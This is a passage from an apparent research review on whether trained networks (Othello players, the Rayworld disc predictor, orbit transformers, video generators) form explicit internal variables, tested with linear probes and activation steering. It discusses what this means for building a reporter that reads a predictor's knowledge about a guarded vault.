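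Brodjian and colleagues studied when such a variable appears by training the same kind of network, with about 25 million parameters, on different versions of the game. After an opening of 20 moves, they changed the colour of one token and pushed the network's activity in the direction that made a linear probe report the new board. They then measured how far the network's prediction was from the correct one for the original board, *d*₀, and for the changed board, *d*₁, counting only the squares where the change affected which moves were legal. The score is

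(*d*₀ − *d*₁) / (*d*₀ + *d*₁),

which is +1 if the prediction fits the changed board perfectly and −1 if it still fits the original one. The table also shows how much of a simple guess's error a linear probe removed, with 1 meaning that it made no mistakes.

| Version of the game | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the network | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.82 |
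| Tokens may go next to any token of one's own colour | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| The same, but tokens never change colour | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, but tokens never change colour | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 |

In standard Othello, the network has an explicit variable for each square and uses it. It appears to build a representation of the board about halfway through its layers and then compute the legal moves from that representation.

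In the last version, a probe reads the board perfectly, but the network doesn't respond when the researchers change it. A probe can read the board just as well from the list of moves, because each token keeps the colour of the player who placed it. Every game also fills the board in the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's square determines its colour and the network doesn't have to represent colour separately. The board is therefore easy to extract in this version, even though the network doesn't use a variable for it.

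The third version is less clear. Its legal moves do depend on colour. One way of changing the board succeeded when Brodjian and colleagues fitted it to a single point in the game, but pushing along the probe's direction failed. As in the search for weather features, such a failure is only weak evidence that the network has no variable.

Even a variable that a network uses may not help it with a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on small sets of labelled games. A network that bases its labels on the board should give two games the same label whenever they lead to the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello did this 70% of the time, compared with 71% for one with no earlier training on the game. In a related test, networks reconstructing the board often got squares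 wrong but produced a board that allowed the right next moves.

This doesn't contradict the other experiments, which concern how a network predicts moves. But a reporter has to learn a new task from a limited number of labelled cases, so even if the predictor has an explicit variable for the diamond, the reporter may learn to answer from something else.

### Discs without positions

Brodjian and colleagues also built Rayworld, which is closer to the SmartVault because the network predicts what a camera will show. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area. The network receives each moment as a row of 128 brightness values, one for each ray from a fixed viewpoint, and predicts the next row. The simulator that produces the rows needs only eight numbers, the positions and velocities of the two discs.

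A linear probe recovers these eight numbers fairly well from the trained network, with an *R*² (the share of the variation that the probe explains) of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. From the raw rows of brightness values, a linear probe reaches only 0.31. But a small neural probe did almost as well on a network with random weights as on the trained one, so much of the position information is easy to extract even without training. The linear probe's higher score on the trained network therefore may not mean that the network has learned where the discs are.

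When Brodjian and colleagues pushed the predictor's activity until the linear probe gave a new position for a disc, the predicted row barely changed, and the score was −0.10. When they instead trained a small network to map the simulator's eight numbers to the predictor's activity, and replaced the activity at one layer with that network's output, the score rose to +0.59.

Brodjian and colleagues explain this difference by how the prediction develops from layer to layer. A rough version of the next row appears by the third layer, and later layers refine it. The network seems to shift its recent rows sideways and make small corrections, without computing where the discs are in two dimensions. The second method succeeds by writing a partly finished picture of the next row. They offer this account as a hypothesis, but it fits all their results well.

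Rayworld is thus a good candidate for a trained predictor that does without the high-level variable. Object positions are easy to extract from the network but apparently not explicit in it. The network instead uses a rough first estimate of the next observation, rather than the physical details or the objects.

In another version of Rayworld, a disc can vanish from view for up to 12 steps, and the network has to retain information about it to predict its return. The probe on the trained network did slightly better here, with an *R*² of 0.91, and training now made a clear difference to what a probe could read. But shifting the network's activations along the probe's direction still failed, so a network can keep track of a hidden object without a variable that researchers can easily find and change.

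Positions became easier to control when Brodjian and colleagues changed the training so that they drew each row from a different viewpoint and gave the network that viewpoint only after its internal state was fixed. In a version with eight rays, the score for pushing along the linear probe's direction rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The state had to work for any viewpoint, so it could not just encode one particular picture and had to contain more information about where things are. The improvement disappeared when the network had access to the earlier rows after receiving the viewpoint.

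This suggests another reason to use many cameras in the vault. If the predictor has no advance information about which view it will have to forecast, using many cameras may push it towards variables that describe the room. But the gain was smaller with 128 rays, and nobody has tested the idea on anything like a vault.

### Predicting orbits without the force

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each presented as a series of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999.

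They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. In the correct formula, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search instead found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), where *m*₁ is one of the masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true positions, velocities and masses.

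The comparison across solar systems is a somewhat unfair test of the network. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a star. A network given only positions can therefore predict the orbit very well without enough information to calculate the force. This does not explain the poor results for our own solar system, where the network would have to learn only a few fixed masses.

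*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the original network received positions. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training it had no indication that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe could recover a bin's position from its symbol with an *R*² of only 0.86. The network could hardly work out a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

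Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions in training, which made long predictions more stable. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use:

| Positions the network could use | Linear probe for the force (*R*²) | Linear probe for the shape of the orbit (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
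| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network given a long record of the planet's positions can fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton. If it is given only two positions, it has to work out the motion from one moment to the next, and the force helps with that. The networks with longer records also predicted better, so training for accurate prediction would favour the ellipse over the force.

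Both versions use familiar concepts. Astronomers have words for the length and width of an ellipse and for the force. But someone who wanted to know the force could find that a very good predictor had a clear variable for something else. Translating is easy in this case, because all the orbits in Liu, Sanborn and colleagues' data obey the same law and the planet's position determines the pull on it. Their probes show that the ellipse or the force can be extracted with little computation. Showing that the networks use these quantities would also require changing them inside the networks and checking whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

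Vafa and colleagues' original network shows no explicit variable for force and no easy way to extract force from it. This failure is evidence about one way of presenting the data, since Liu, Sanborn and colleagues got a very different result with the same general type of network.

### Depth, motion and gravity in image and video models

In 2023 Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the depth of a scene inside an image generator trained without depth data, and that changing this information changed the picture. This is fairly good evidence that the generator has an explicit variable for depth. In the same year, Du and colleagues recovered the shape of surfaces from image generators by adding and training a small number of weights. Their result shows that surface shape can be extracted with little added training, but it is weaker evidence of an explicit variable because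 the added weights do part of the computation.

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) studies V-JEPA, a video model trained to fill in hidden parts of videos by predicting its own internal summary of them instead of their pixels. The paper reports that the model could tell videos that obey the laws of physics from videos that break them, without training for that task.

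In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of its successor, V-JEPA 2, and of a similar model. The probes had to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might vanish or turn from a cube into a cone. The probes did little better than chance in the early layers. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%.

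In simple videos of a moving ball, speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers, but direction became readable only at this transition. The parts of the model's activity that carried direction were almost entirely separate from those that carried whether a video was possible, which suggests that the model does not work out the direction first and then use it to judge possibility. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions, and researchers had to change many of them together to control it. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models do not work like a physics engine, which keeps a few numbers for each object and uses them for every purpose. Physical quantities could be extracted easily from the models, but there was little sign of a compact variable for each.

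In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, which start from noise and remove it step by step. They used a physics simulator to make 200 videos each of rolling balls, colliding balls and flying objects. They then added noise, gave the noisy videos to the models, and trained linear probes to recover the quantities the simulator had used.

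Gravity is the most informative case because a single picture does not show it. The probes recovered the strength of gravity from the models' activity at a single moment in the video with an *R*² between 0.41 and 0.81. Probes applied to the compressed video that the models receive reached at most 0.12, even without noise. The models must therefore have combined information from several moments, rather than the probes merely finding gravity in the input.

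Most of this information was at the moving object. A probe that read only the 1% to 2% of the activity around the object performed better than one that averaged over the whole scene. Its performance also held up better under changes such as a soda can in place of the ball or a different floor, at least in Wan and CogVideoX. But the probe got the object's location from the simulator, so a reporter that had to find the diamond first would need an extra step.

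The collision videos show how far a model tracks contact between objects. Probes could recover a ball's speed after the collision from the models' activity for the moments before it, though less accurately than from activity for the moments after. The models process the whole clip at once, so later moments can influence the activity for earlier ones, and the result does not mean that the models foresee collisions.

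Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the models use the information that the probes read. They took videos in which a ball would have rolled left and pushed the models' activity towards "right" during the early, noisy steps. This reversed the ball more often than asking for a ball that rolls right did. Asking worked in 30% of cases for Wan and in 4% or fewer for the other two models. Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right. The models therefore appear to use a representation of direction, though a large one, since the intervention needed a separate change for every small patch of the video.

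Kneifl and colleagues could not steer other quantities in the same way. For speed and gravity, they have so far shown only that the information is easy to extract. They also report that *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) damaged one part of a video generator at a time and found that the layers that best revealed whether a video was physically plausible were not necessarily the ones that most influenced the result. A probe can therefore work well on one part of the model even though the computation that produces the video depends on another.
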